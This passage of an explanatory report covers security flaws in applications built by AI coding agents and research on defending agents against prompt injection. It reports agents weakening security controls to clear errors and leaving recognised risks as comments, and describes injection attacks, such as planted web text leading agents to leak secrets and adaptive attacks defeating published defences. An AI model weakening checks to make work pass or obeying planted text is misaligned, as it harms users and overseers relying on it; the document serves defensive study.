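Larger applications had more flaws in total but fewer per line. Those with up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 flaws per 1,000 lines, and those with more than 20,000 had 0.22. A small application still had about two flaws on average, so a simple site isn't necessarily safe.

### Eight causes

Two authors also examined the code, commit history and comments behind each flaw to work out its cause, then sorted the flaws into eight groups by cause. The last column gives the share of each group that they rated high or critical. The figure for invented technical details is calculated from their totals.

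| Cause | What happens | Share of flaws | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated security rules | The request doesn't mention a necessary protection, and the agent leaves it out | 55.5% | 58% |
| Design for a demonstration | The agent builds in a placeholder, such as fake encryption, because it is good enough to show | 14.7% | 79% |
| Incomplete changes | A protection covers some of the code but not all of it | 9.3% | 66% |
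| Side effects of a repair | The agent removes an error by weakening a security control | 8.4% | 77% |
| Steps left to the user | The agent assumes the user will, for example, keep a secret file out of a public project | 6.1% | 67% |
| Forgotten tasks | Temporary code goes online unfinished | 4.2% | 90% |
| Invented technical details | The code relies on something that doesn't exist, and the failure goes unnoticed | 1.1% | 62% |
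| Insecure instructions | The user asks for an unsafe design | 0.8% | 100% |

In one incomplete change, the agent wrote a check that rejected anyone without an access key. It applied the check to a new group of routes, the addresses where the application's server accepts requests. It left open the 11 old routes, which handled jobs such as transcribing audio.

Another application didn't check passwords at login. The server looked up the email address that a visitor typed and logged the visitor in, so an attacker who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. A TODO comment in the code was a reminder to check the password once the database had a field for it, but nobody added the check.

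Human programmers forget reminders too, but Deng and colleagues point out that a conventional team has several chances to catch the forgotten ones, such as a code review or a check before release. An application built in eight days, directed by someone who doesn't read code, may get no such checks.

The largest group fits the benchmark results, where agents often left out protections that the task didn't mention. Someone who asks for a booking site is unlikely to add that the server must check every request, and the site works without those checks.

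The 55.5% share is less certain than the number of flaws because the reviewers worked from what was in the project, which may not include the user's conversation with the agent. Deng and colleagues give this as the reason they found so few insecure instructions. Some of the flaws they attributed to unstated rules could therefore come from users who asked for something unsafe, or who stated the rule but the agent didn't follow it.

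### How far the audit reaches

Because the estimate comes from a random sample of 200, the true share of affected applications could be anywhere from about 86% to 94%. The bigger uncertainty is whether these applications resemble others. All were open-source projects on GitHub that contained traces of one of two tools. Results were similar for both tools, which is somewhat reassuring, but a company's private application might have had a professional review. The selection rules also didn't require an application to have any users, so an abandoned hobby site counted as much as a clinic's site.

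Some evidence comes from outside this group. TechRadar's *Nearly all firms admit they have shipped code they know is vulnerable* cites a May 2026 Wired report that researchers had found more than 5,000 vibe-coded applications exposing company or personal data on the open web. We can't calculate a rate from that figure without knowing how many applications the researchers checked.

AI did much of the auditing, so the researchers tested how much it missed. Two outside experts examined 20 of the applications without seeing the audit reports and found no new flaws. The audit method also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application. However, Claude Code was checking applications it had written, so it may have missed flaws that it had also overlooked while writing them. The second auditor, which used an OpenAI model, reduces that risk.

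The audit had no matched group of human-written applications. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of the applications in their sample and cite OWASP's figure of 3.74%, but they warn against comparing the two directly because the scope and methods differ so much. Four AI audits and a manual review would probably reveal flaws in many human-written websites too.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, ran Semgrep, a static analyser, before and after each commit to count new security warnings. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 for those that people wrote alone. The people and tasks probably differed between the groups, and a warning isn't a proven vulnerability. Still, the jointly written commits added nearly as few warnings as the human ones, which suggests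 that human involvement makes a large difference.

### Lovable's missing database rules

A Lovable site usually stores its data with another company, Supabase. The visitor's browser queries the database directly, using a key that anyone can see, whereas on the expenses site the company's server checks each request. Direct access is safe only if the database has proper row-level security, which is a set of rules for which rows each person may read or change.

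On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer changed one query on Linkable, a Lovable site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages, and got back the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. He and a colleague then wrote a script to try the same thing on the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). It worked on 170 of the projects (10.3%), at 303 database addresses. The data included phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services. Some of the tables may have been public on purpose, but the script also skipped every page behind a login, so it may have missed other exposed tables.

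In May, Palmer went back to Linkable. The database now had rules for logged-in users, but he could get around them by removing the login details from his request. He added a record marked as paid without paying anything.

Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, which is a reason for caution about his criticism. But his main finding has independent support. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, reports that another engineer said he found people's debts, home addresses and secret keys in 47 minutes on sites that Lovable recommended.

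Lovable added a security scan in April. According to Palmer, the scan only checked whether a database had any rules, so it would pass a site whose rules didn't work. After he published the CVE on 29 May, Lovable wrote on X that "we're not yet where we want to be in terms of security" and promised to keep improving. Lovable also disputes the CVE, and the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* records the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

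Lovable has a point, because customers choose what data to collect and can set up a Supabase database safely. But it sells to people with no technical training, who can hardly take responsibility for a setting they have never heard of. In April it had told them that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it suggested a human review for sensitive data. Alex Stamos, then head of security at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that giving users direct access to a database can be done correctly, but that the odds of doing so are "extremely low".

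An application can also have an access check that works backwards. In February 2026, Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found an education application hosted on Lovable that blocked logged-in users and gave anonymous visitors full access. It exposed 18,697 user records, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

### Moltbook

Missing row-level security also exposed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous within days in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that he hadn't written a single line of its code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz explains that its researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and found the database key within minutes. Supabase intends such keys to be public, but without row-level security, this one let anyone read and change every table.

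The tables held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. An attacker with an agent's token could post as that agent. Wiz doesn't claim that criminals had copied the data.

The ability to change tables was arguably worse. Wiz tested it by changing the title of one post. Agents read the posts on Moltbook, so a stranger could have exposed thousands of them to a prompt injection by editing a popular post. A flaw in AI-written code would then have helped to spread the injection.

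Moltbook's team closed the holes about three hours after Wiz first made contact on 31 January, but needed four rounds of repairs. The team turned on protection table by table, which makes it easy to miss one. After the first two rounds, which protected the agents' tokens and private messages, Wiz could still edit posts. After the third, Wiz found another table with more than 29,000 email addresses.

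### Tracing a CVE to an AI tool

*Vibe Security Radar*, a project at Georgia Tech's SSLab, tries to count published vulnerabilities in code that AI tools wrote. It lists 78 cases between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them of high or critical severity. Panorama's *Vibe Coding* found the same count after mid-July, so the Radar offers no evidence about the months since March.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains how the project connects a vulnerability to an AI tool:

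1. It takes a public security advisory and finds the commit that fixed the flaw.
2. It searches the project's history for the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines.
3. It checks that earlier commit for the signature of one of 40 AI tools, such as a line that credits Claude as co-author.
4. A language model judges whether the commit really caused the flaw.

The method misses cases. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories came with a fix, which leaves about 11,200 to trace. Some tools leave no signature, developers can delete the signatures that others leave, and the Radar can't examine closed-source code. The project's founder estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. That would be roughly 400 to 800 cases.

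Many vibe-coded applications would never appear in such a count, because CVEs mostly cover products that many people install or use. A flaw in one small company's website seldom gets one. Lovable's CVE counts as one entry, although Palmer found exposed data in 170 projects.

The Radar can also overcount. The language model may misclassify borderline cases, and a signature proves only that an AI tool contributed to the commit, even though a professional may have read every line.

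Infosecurity Magazine reports that the monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. More AI-written code is a likely reason, but a single heavily examined project can also shift numbers this small. Five of the ten recent cases on the Radar's front page, for example, are flaws in OpenClaw. There is also no comparable count for human-written code, so the figures don't prove that AI produces more vulnerabilities than programmers do, as Panorama notes.

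### More code, less review

The number of flaws that an organisation ships depends on three things:

flaws shipped = code volume × flaw density × share of flaws that review misses

Suppose a team writes 100,000 lines a month with 0.4 flaws per 1,000 lines, and its reviewers miss half of them. The team ships 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 flaws a month. With AI, it doubles its output with the same flaw rate. Its reviewers have no extra time, so they now miss three-quarters of the flaws. The team ships 200 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 60 flaws a month, three times as many.

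*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a July study of a company with a mandate to double output, shows that something like this can happen to code review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests per developer rose to about 1.8 times their earlier level. If those figures apply to the same period, the number of pull requests per developer that no other person reviewed rose about fivefold (1.8 × 32% ÷ 11%).

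That doesn't mean there were five times as many flaws, because the automated reviewers presumably caught some, and the changes people skipped may have been mostly trivial. When people did review AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments than on other changes, and approval took longer.

The company accepted AI-written changes as often as others, and the number it later reversed grew more slowly than the total. Neither result is strong evidence that the code is secure. According to the study, the acceptance rate means little once review becomes lenient or automated. Developers tend to reverse changes that visibly break something, but a missing access check causes no visible failure until an attacker finds it.

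Review also looks thin in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the accepted pull requests that people had written with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations and reports that human comments per 1,000 lines fell for both AI-written and other changes. AI-written changes were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Reviewers may therefore be commenting less because they have too much code to read, whoever wrote it, rather than because they treat AI code more leniently.

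In a survey by Checkmarx, which sells security tools, 75% of organisations said they often or sometimes deploy code they know is vulnerable, according to TechRadar.

In pure vibe coding nobody reviews the code, so the last factor in the formula is close to 1 unless the agent catches its own mistakes. The number of new applications therefore matters a great deal. Deng and colleagues cite Lovable's report of more than 100,000 a day in early 2026. If one in a hundred went online, with an average of six flaws each, as in the audited applications, they would add about 6,000 flaws to the public internet every day.

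## What reduces the flaws in AI-generated code?

Coding agents often leave out protections that they are able to write. Asking for better code can greatly reduce the flaws, depending on how the user asks, but it doesn't remove all of them.

### Seventy flaws, run again

After auditing vibe-coded applications, Deng and colleagues tested what might have prevented the flaws. They randomly picked 70 flaws from seven of their eight causes, leaving out invented technical details because those are hard to reproduce. For each flaw, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

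The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of its family, with ordinary agent software and a short request like one a non-expert might write. Seven other configurations each changed one thing from the baseline. With three repeats, there were 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs, or 210 per configuration.

| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Ask for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
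| Add a skill file about security | 11.9% |
| Ask for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Use a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Use a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Give a detailed technical request | 45.7% |

Every flaw in the sample had already happened once, and some would have been absent from a second attempt by chance. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and configuration, three identical runs didn't all give the same result. The baseline's 25.7% therefore doesn't mean that Terra would have avoided three-quarters of the original flaws through skill, and the differences between the rows are more informative than the rates.

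The request for production-ready code more than halved the rate, even though it didn't mention security. It worked especially well on unstated security rules, where the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The security skill helped agents apply a protection everywhere it belonged, but it made no difference to forgotten tasks, such as a password check left for later in a code comment.

The detailed technical request produced the worst result. After reading the agents' working records, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agents followed the detailed instructions more literally and had less room for their own judgement about security, but the researchers didn't test that explanation separately. The detailed requests also never named the missing protection, so the result isn't evidence against detailed requests that do name it. The researchers advise users to avoid technical details they don't fully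 understand.

In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw returned (20.7%), the agent had explicitly recognised the risk. It often left a warning or a comment in the code instead of fixing it, which is little use to someone who doesn't read the code. Deng and colleagues want agent software to block completion while a known risk is unresolved. That could help in these runs, but in the rest the agent never acknowledged a risk that could trigger the block.

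### One sentence about security

Wu and colleagues reran all 450 tasks of the Last Secure Code Benchmark on four models with one extra sentence asking for a secure implementation without plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Works and is secure, no reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

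The share of working programs changed by at most about three percentage points. With the reminder, a little over half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were secure, up from 27.7%. Three of the models could evidently write more secure code than they did without the reminder.

DeepSeek may have had less knowledge to draw on. Security experts who examined its failures in the main runs found large gaps in basic defences, including checks that validated nothing.

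A general reminder also can't specify which data is private. Even with the reminder, the models almost never prevented information exposure or stopped a server from fetching forbidden addresses. Endor Labs tells its agents to follow good security practice, and the best of them still produce secure code for only about a third of its tasks.

### Stating the requirements

A company can also tell the agent which protections a task needs. Farinha (2026) tested this in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* with an MCP server that matches a task's description to a manual of security requirements. The agent receives a list of relevant requirements, such as input validation, but no ready-made code.

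On 59 short Python tasks, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, but the share that passed every functional test fell from 42.4% to 33.9%. The number of programs that passed both sets of tests rose from 12 to 18, too small a change to rule out chance.

On 28 BaxBench tasks, adding the requirements raised the share of working programs that withstood the attacks from 65% to 86%, but the company would have gained only one more program that was both working and secure. Without the requirements, 26 programs worked and 17 of those withstood the attacks. With them, 21 worked and 18 of those withstood the attacks.

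Some of the lost programs were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters and so rejected the test's five-character password, which is arguably a fault in the test. Others had ordinary bugs. For example, one validator rejected every valid expression.

The list also has to include the right requirement. In one task, none of the 41 requirements covered patterns that take a very long time to match, and the program failed the test for that weakness. Farinha wrote the manual, built the server and ran each task only once per condition, so the method needs an independent test.

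### Training on security outcomes

Model developers can also change the model itself. In the SecureVibe project, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B, an open model, in two stages. It first learned from examples of four jobs:

- building a feature from an ordinary description
- building one with guidance about the likely weakness
- working out which security requirements a description leaves unstated
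- writing tests that distinguish a vulnerable program from a secure one.

In the second stage, the model attempted tasks and learned from the results. One version received a score of 1 for a program that passed both functional and security tests, 0.5 for a program that passed only the functional tests, and −0.5 for a program that failed both. Another version learned to imitate the output of a copy that had been given a hint about the vulnerability, without receiving the hint itself.

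The score-based version's share of working and secure programs rose from 18.5% to 33.9% when it built web services from scratch, on tasks it hadn't seen in training. On features for existing projects, the best version improved only from 13.3% to 15.3%. The model had fewer successes to learn from on existing projects, where 15% of training attempts earned the full score, compared with about 30% for web services.

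Training the model only by showing it secure solutions reduced the share of its programs that were secure to 9.3% on existing projects, although more of its programs worked. Wang and colleagues think the model copied how to build the feature without learning to look for the risk.

The benefits of the full method partly carried over to new kinds of weakness. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving types of weakness absent from the training data, the hint-based version produced 15 working and secure programs, up from six. But the model was fairly weak and learned partly from examples by stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, so the strongest models might gain less from the same training.

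### A second agent

*MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides code generation among four agents. A planner sets out what the program must do, and a coder writes a draft. A security advisor looks for likely weaknesses, consults published standards and writes guidelines for the task. The coder then writes a new version, which a reviewer checks separately for function and security. The reviewer can send it back for repairs up to twice.

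On BaxBench, this raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 42.4% to 61.2% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 35.7% to 51.5% with GPT-5.1. Most of the gain came from getting more programs to work. With Sonnet 5, the share of programs that worked rose from 58.2% to 79.3%, while the share of working programs that were secure rose only from about 73% to 77%.

In a test with the older GPT-4o, the reviewer added little once the coder had good guidelines. On 119 short tasks, the model alone produced working and secure code 50.4% of the time. Adding only the reviewer raised this to 62.2%, and adding only the security advisor raised it to 66.4%. All four agents together reached 70.6%, and removing the reviewer lowered this to 68.1%.

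A reviewer that uses a different model might notice more flaws. Wu and colleagues found that 44.0% of the benchmark's tasks were secured by at least one of their six models, while the best single model secured 25.1%. A team choosing among the six programs for each task could therefore secure at most 44.0%, and only if it recognised a secure program whenever there was one.

### How a scanner sees a missing check

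Suppose the accounts employee's supplier page fetches payments like this:

```
cursor.execute("select * from payments where supplier = ?", [supplier_id])
```

This is a parameterised query, so a visitor can't inject SQL. But if `supplier_id` comes from the page's address, a supplier can change it and read someone else's payments. The line is correct, but nothing checks whether the ID belongs to the logged-in user.

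Some static analysers match patterns of dangerous code, and others trace how data moves through the program. They are good at finding a query that joins a visitor's text to a command, but *SPLASH* (2026) explains that a missing check often leaves no pattern to match. A rule that flagged every query without a check would also flag queries to a public product catalogue, because the code alone may not show which records the company wants to keep private.

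Specialised tools try to infer this from the rest of the program. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) describes detectors that compare similar parts of an application to find one that lacks a check the others have. Such a tool could flag the 11 old routes left open in the vibe-coded application, because its new routes were protected. It would have much less to compare if the agent had never written an access check anywhere.

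A clean scan is also weak evidence that code is free of other flaws. In *Broken by Default* (2026), standard tools caught only two of 90 flaws that the researchers had proved mathematically in AI-written code. Many of the 90 involved memory-size calculations that can overflow. Analysers also raise many false alarms, according to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026).

### People and release gates

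The scanner can't determine who should be allowed to see the payments, but a human reviewer can ask. The reviewer can then test access without reading the code, by logging in as one supplier and trying to open another's records, much as Palmer exposed Linkable's users by changing one query. But the reviewer has to think of trying this, and one who reads only the changed lines may not notice that a check is missing elsewhere.

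A release gate is an automatic check that a program must pass before it is published. Xie's VibeGuard is a release gate that checks the files about to be published for private keys, passwords, debugging files and loosely specified packages. Code scanners may overlook these problems because the program itself can be sound. VibeGuard blocked a replica of the packaging mistake that exposed Claude Code's source code.

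VibeGuard made the right decision on all eight of its test projects, but Xie built those projects and planted the flaws, so real software will be harder. VibeGuard also never runs the program, and it would pass the supplier page if the published files contained no secrets or other packaging faults.

A company could add the two-supplier test to its gate, which would stop the page. But somebody would first have to decide who may see which records and write that down, because the gate can't determine it automatically. The accounts employee never made that decision.

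### Can AI review keep up with AI coding?

An optimistic view is that AI will find flaws faster than AI coding adds them. Current systems can find many flaws, including missing access checks. In Deng and colleagues' audit, people confirmed 92% of the candidate flaws that passed the AI's own checks.

The initial AI audits took 128 hours of computing time for 200 applications, or about 39 minutes each. At that speed, 27 audits running at once around the clock could cover 1,000 new applications a day. These figures don't include the later checks, which matter because the audits produced about 56 raw reports per application, many of them duplicates, and only about six confirmed flaws.

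Flaws are being fixed more slowly than AI finds them. Anthropic reported 1,596 verified vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source projects over about nine weeks in spring 2026. Outside firms confirmed 90.8% of those they checked. According to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), the security company Tuskira calculated that the model found about 25 vulnerabilities a day, while maintainers visibly fixed about 1.5. About 6% had a fix when Tuskira took its count.

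That figure is probably too low, because some maintainers publish fixes quietly and the latest reports had been open for only a short time. The projects also weren't necessarily written by AI, so the figures can't show whether AI finds flaws faster than AI coding adds them. They do show that finding a flaw is very different from removing it. According to Help Net Security, maintainers typically acknowledged a report within hours, but Tuskira estimates that a fix takes three to five months to reach the companies that use the software. Companies have to test a fix first, because a stricter check can reject input that used to work.

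AI review is more promising before release, because an agent can repair the code straight away and no customer has to install an update. AI could audit the supplier page, repair it and audit it again in an afternoon. Once the page is online, the employee has to learn of the flaw, understand that it matters and get it fixed, and until then anyone who finds the page can read the payments.

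## What limits the harm from prompt injection?

A company can try to stop its assistant's model from obeying planted text, or it can restrict what the assistant can do if the model obeys anyway. Better training and filters are easy to adopt, but attackers who adjust their methods have got past most of them. Restrictions on the assistant have held up better, though they also prevent some useful work.

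### Training a model to rank instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks text by its source. The developer's instructions rank highest, then the user's, then text from tools. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described how to train a model to follow such a ranking. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, the model learns to answer as though the lower one weren't there. It can still follow lower-ranked instructions that don't conflict, such as a user's request for an answer in Spanish.

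*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes a related method, which makes its own training examples:

1. Take an exercise that consists of an instruction and some data, such as a request to summarise a letter.
2. Insert an unrelated exercise at a random place in the letter.
3. Record the model's own answer to the original exercise as the preferred response, and its answer to the unrelated exercise as the rejected one.
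4. Train the model to favour the preferred response over the rejected one.

The random position and the use of the model's own answers help keep the training from changing unrelated behaviour. The trained model costs no more to run than the original.

Training makes models less likely to follow planted instructions, but they sometimes still do. Rahman and Kim tested a SecAlign-trained agent on web pages that presented leaking a fake secret as a routine technical step. The agent still leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials. SecAlign trains models on planted instructions that are unrelated to the user's task, which may be why it gave little protection against text that looked like part of the task.

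### Marking untrusted text

Developers can also change the prompt without changing the model. With spotlighting, the surrounding program puts identifying characters around all tool output. With sandwiching, it repeats the user's request after the tool output, so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

Both are easy to add, but they depend on the model following the marks or the reminder, and models often respond more to how a text sounds than to its label. When Rahman and Kim kept instructions and data in separate channels, the agent still leaked the secret in 38.8% of trials, no better than their results without a defense.

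Changing the developer's instructions worked much better in the same experiment. A rule against disclosing the secret "in any form" reduced the leak rate from 31.9% to zero. But when the instructions listed specific prohibited behaviours and left out that phrase, the leak rate was 48.8%. A company could easily write the weaker version without realising it was weaker.

### One real alert in 500

A detector is a separate program that classifies text as harmless or as an injection before the agent's model reads it. Some detectors are small classifiers, and others are language models that remove suspicious passages.

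Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a company's assistant reads 1,000,000 documents, of which 10 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones:

true alerts = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Only about one alert in 500 is real, so staff who investigate alerts will soon expect every one to be false. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one document in 100,000 for half of the alerts to be real.

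Ten malicious documents in a million is close to the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web. A company that attackers specifically target would see more. If 1,000 of the million documents were malicious, about one alert in six would be real.

The company could have the detector delete flagged text automatically to save staff time. But each false alarm would then remove text the assistant may need, such as a supplier's payment terms.

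### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

A detector's accuracy also falls once attackers work around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including spotlighting, sandwiching and Meta-SecAlign. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12, and none was robust.

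AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, but attacks adapted to these defenses succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together found successful attacks in every scenario they tried.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, access to the model's internals. Few criminals would have both. They did so because security engineers normally judge a defence by the strongest attacker it might face. They tested each defence alone, and the benchmarks differed between defences, so their results don't show which of the 12 is best or how well several would work together.

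Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) reply to the study in *AutoDojo*. They call it a valuable worst-case test but object that its attacks are hard to repeat because they often needed human help. They used a weaker, automated attacker that has a small budget and sees only whether an attempt worked. The table shows their results on AgentDojo for an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model.

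| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Flags injections | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Flags injections | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Plans the tool calls, then checks any deviation | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Without a defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so the filters helped, but much less than results from the fixed attack suggested. With PIGuard or ProtectAI, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

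Results varied between models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded just 0.3% of the time even without a defence, so any product would have looked effective on that test.

Attacks also succeeded less often when the user's request was more precise. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". For the two more precise kinds of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 54.2% of cases where a document determined the action and 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything. An employee who asks the assistant to answer one invoice query is therefore safer than one who asks it to deal with her inbox.

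Papers on newer defences again report attack success rates close to zero. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pauses before an action and reruns the decision with a cleaned copy of the outside text, without carrying out any actions. If the agent would no longer take the action, the system removes the suspicious instructions and lets the agent continue. No attack succeeded in the paper's main AgentDojo tests, and agents still completed 76.1% of users' tasks under attack.

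AgentSentry's designers tested it against adaptive attacks, which many earlier teams didn't do with their own defences. But most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked nearly perfect in their designers' tests. AgentSentry's false alarm rate of 2% to 5% is well above the 0.5% in the million-document example.

### Planning before reading

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which can limit the harm from an injection without recognising it. It combines the idea behind Hardy's capabilities with Willison's 2023 suggestion to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how it works.

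Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to tell a supplier, Harlow Paper, when the company will pay the invoice in its latest email. A simplified CaMeL plan might look like this:

```
email  = latest_email("Harlow Paper")
number = ask_reader("Find the invoice number", email)
date   = payment_date(number)
send_email(address_book("Harlow Paper"), date)
```

1. The planning model sees the employee's request and writes this program. It hasn't read the email, so nothing in the email can affect the plan.
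2. An interpreter, an ordinary program with fixed rules, runs the plan line by line and fetches the email.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the invoice number. This model has no tools. A planted request for the supplier list can at most make it return a wrong value.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The payment date inherits a label from the invoice number, because the program used one to find the other.
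5. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short piece of code that checks the call and its labels. It then allows or blocks the call.

The labels matter because an attacker can do damage without changing the plan. If planted text makes the reading model return another company's invoice number, the program will follow the same steps, look up that company's payment date and try to email it to Harlow Paper. The policy blocks the email because the date's label doesn't list Harlow Paper as a permitted reader.

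### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

In Debenedetti and colleagues' own AgentDojo tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other researchers disagree about whether such a small loss is typical. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. But in Ma and colleagues' tests of ten defences, CaMeL caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models, although it was the most effective defence overall.

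*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports an even sharper trade-off. With CaMeL's policy checks on, every attack failed, but the number of completed tasks collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model, so separating the two models was not enough without the policy checks.

The drop in performance probably depends on how well the planning model writes programs and how strict the policies are. Several of Ma and colleagues' agents used small models, which may write worse plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the drop will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But even a perfect planner would have trouble with tasks where the next step depends on what a document says, because it has to write the plan before any model reads the document.

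CaMeL's protection also depends on its policies covering the right cases. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks in which planted text passes for a trusted part of a record. These attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time with CaMeL's normal tracking and never in its strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, such as when a value determines which branch of the program runs. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real workplaces than for a benchmark.

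This kind of defence can't stop some attacks. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, four independently designed systems failed on the same few AgentDojo cases. In one, the user delegates the decision to a document by asking the agent to make the payment it describes, but an attacker has changed the document. CaMeL would also let the reading model produce a false summary if no policy prohibits showing it to the employee.

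Attacks on long-term memory expose another gap. Chang and colleagues point out that a system may store an attacker's rule and treat it as trusted guidance in a later session. A system that tracks sources within one session also needs to control what enters memory and keep source labels attached to what it stores.

### CaMeL's successors

CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan runs. It maps every order in which the plan's steps could happen, then checks the map against rules that cover the whole job. For example, a rule in an office might forbid the assistant from changing a supplier's bank details before someone has confirmed them. CaMeL would detect a missing confirmation only when it reached the change, perhaps after a long run. CaMeLoT detects it at the start and gives the planning model the sequence that broke the rule, so the model can repair the plan. Because the map allows loops to repeat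 any number of times, CaMeLoT may also reject some safe plans.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to several agents that work together. Another system, ROPE, allows a sensitive detail, such as a payee, in a tool call only if the detail traces back to the user. In tests by Ma and colleagues, some of whom also designed ROPE, it reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a system called RANDORI achieved near-perfect security without completing fewer tasks. If outside tests confirm this, the trade-off between security and usefulness would be much less severe than CaMeL's results suggest.

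### Permission rules

A company can also put rules around the tools of an ordinary agent. *Progent* (2025) presents a system that checks each tool call against rules for which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. For example, the rules could let the office assistant send mail only to addresses in the supplier list. The system blocks any call that breaks the rules, however persuasive the planted text was.

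A language model can write the rules for each request and update them as the work proceeds. This saves labour and keeps permissions close to what the task needs. In Ma and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Progent lowered the task completion rate by up to seven percentage points.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies three weaknesses in rules that restrict a model's tool calls. People make mistakes when they write the rules by hand. The rules don't block harmful text in the model's answers. And a model that updates the rules after reading a malicious tool result may loosen them. A company could prevent this last problem by letting the model remove permissions during a task but never add any, although some tasks would then fail halfway.

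Meta proposed a simpler rule for designers in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property also covers harmful actions such as deleting a file.

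The office assistant has all three when it answers mail. The company could divide the work so that one session reads mail and company files but can only show the employee a draft. A second session, which reads nothing but the draft, would send it after she had checked it. But the draft carries text from one session to the other, so her check is the only barrier between the attacker and the outgoing mail.

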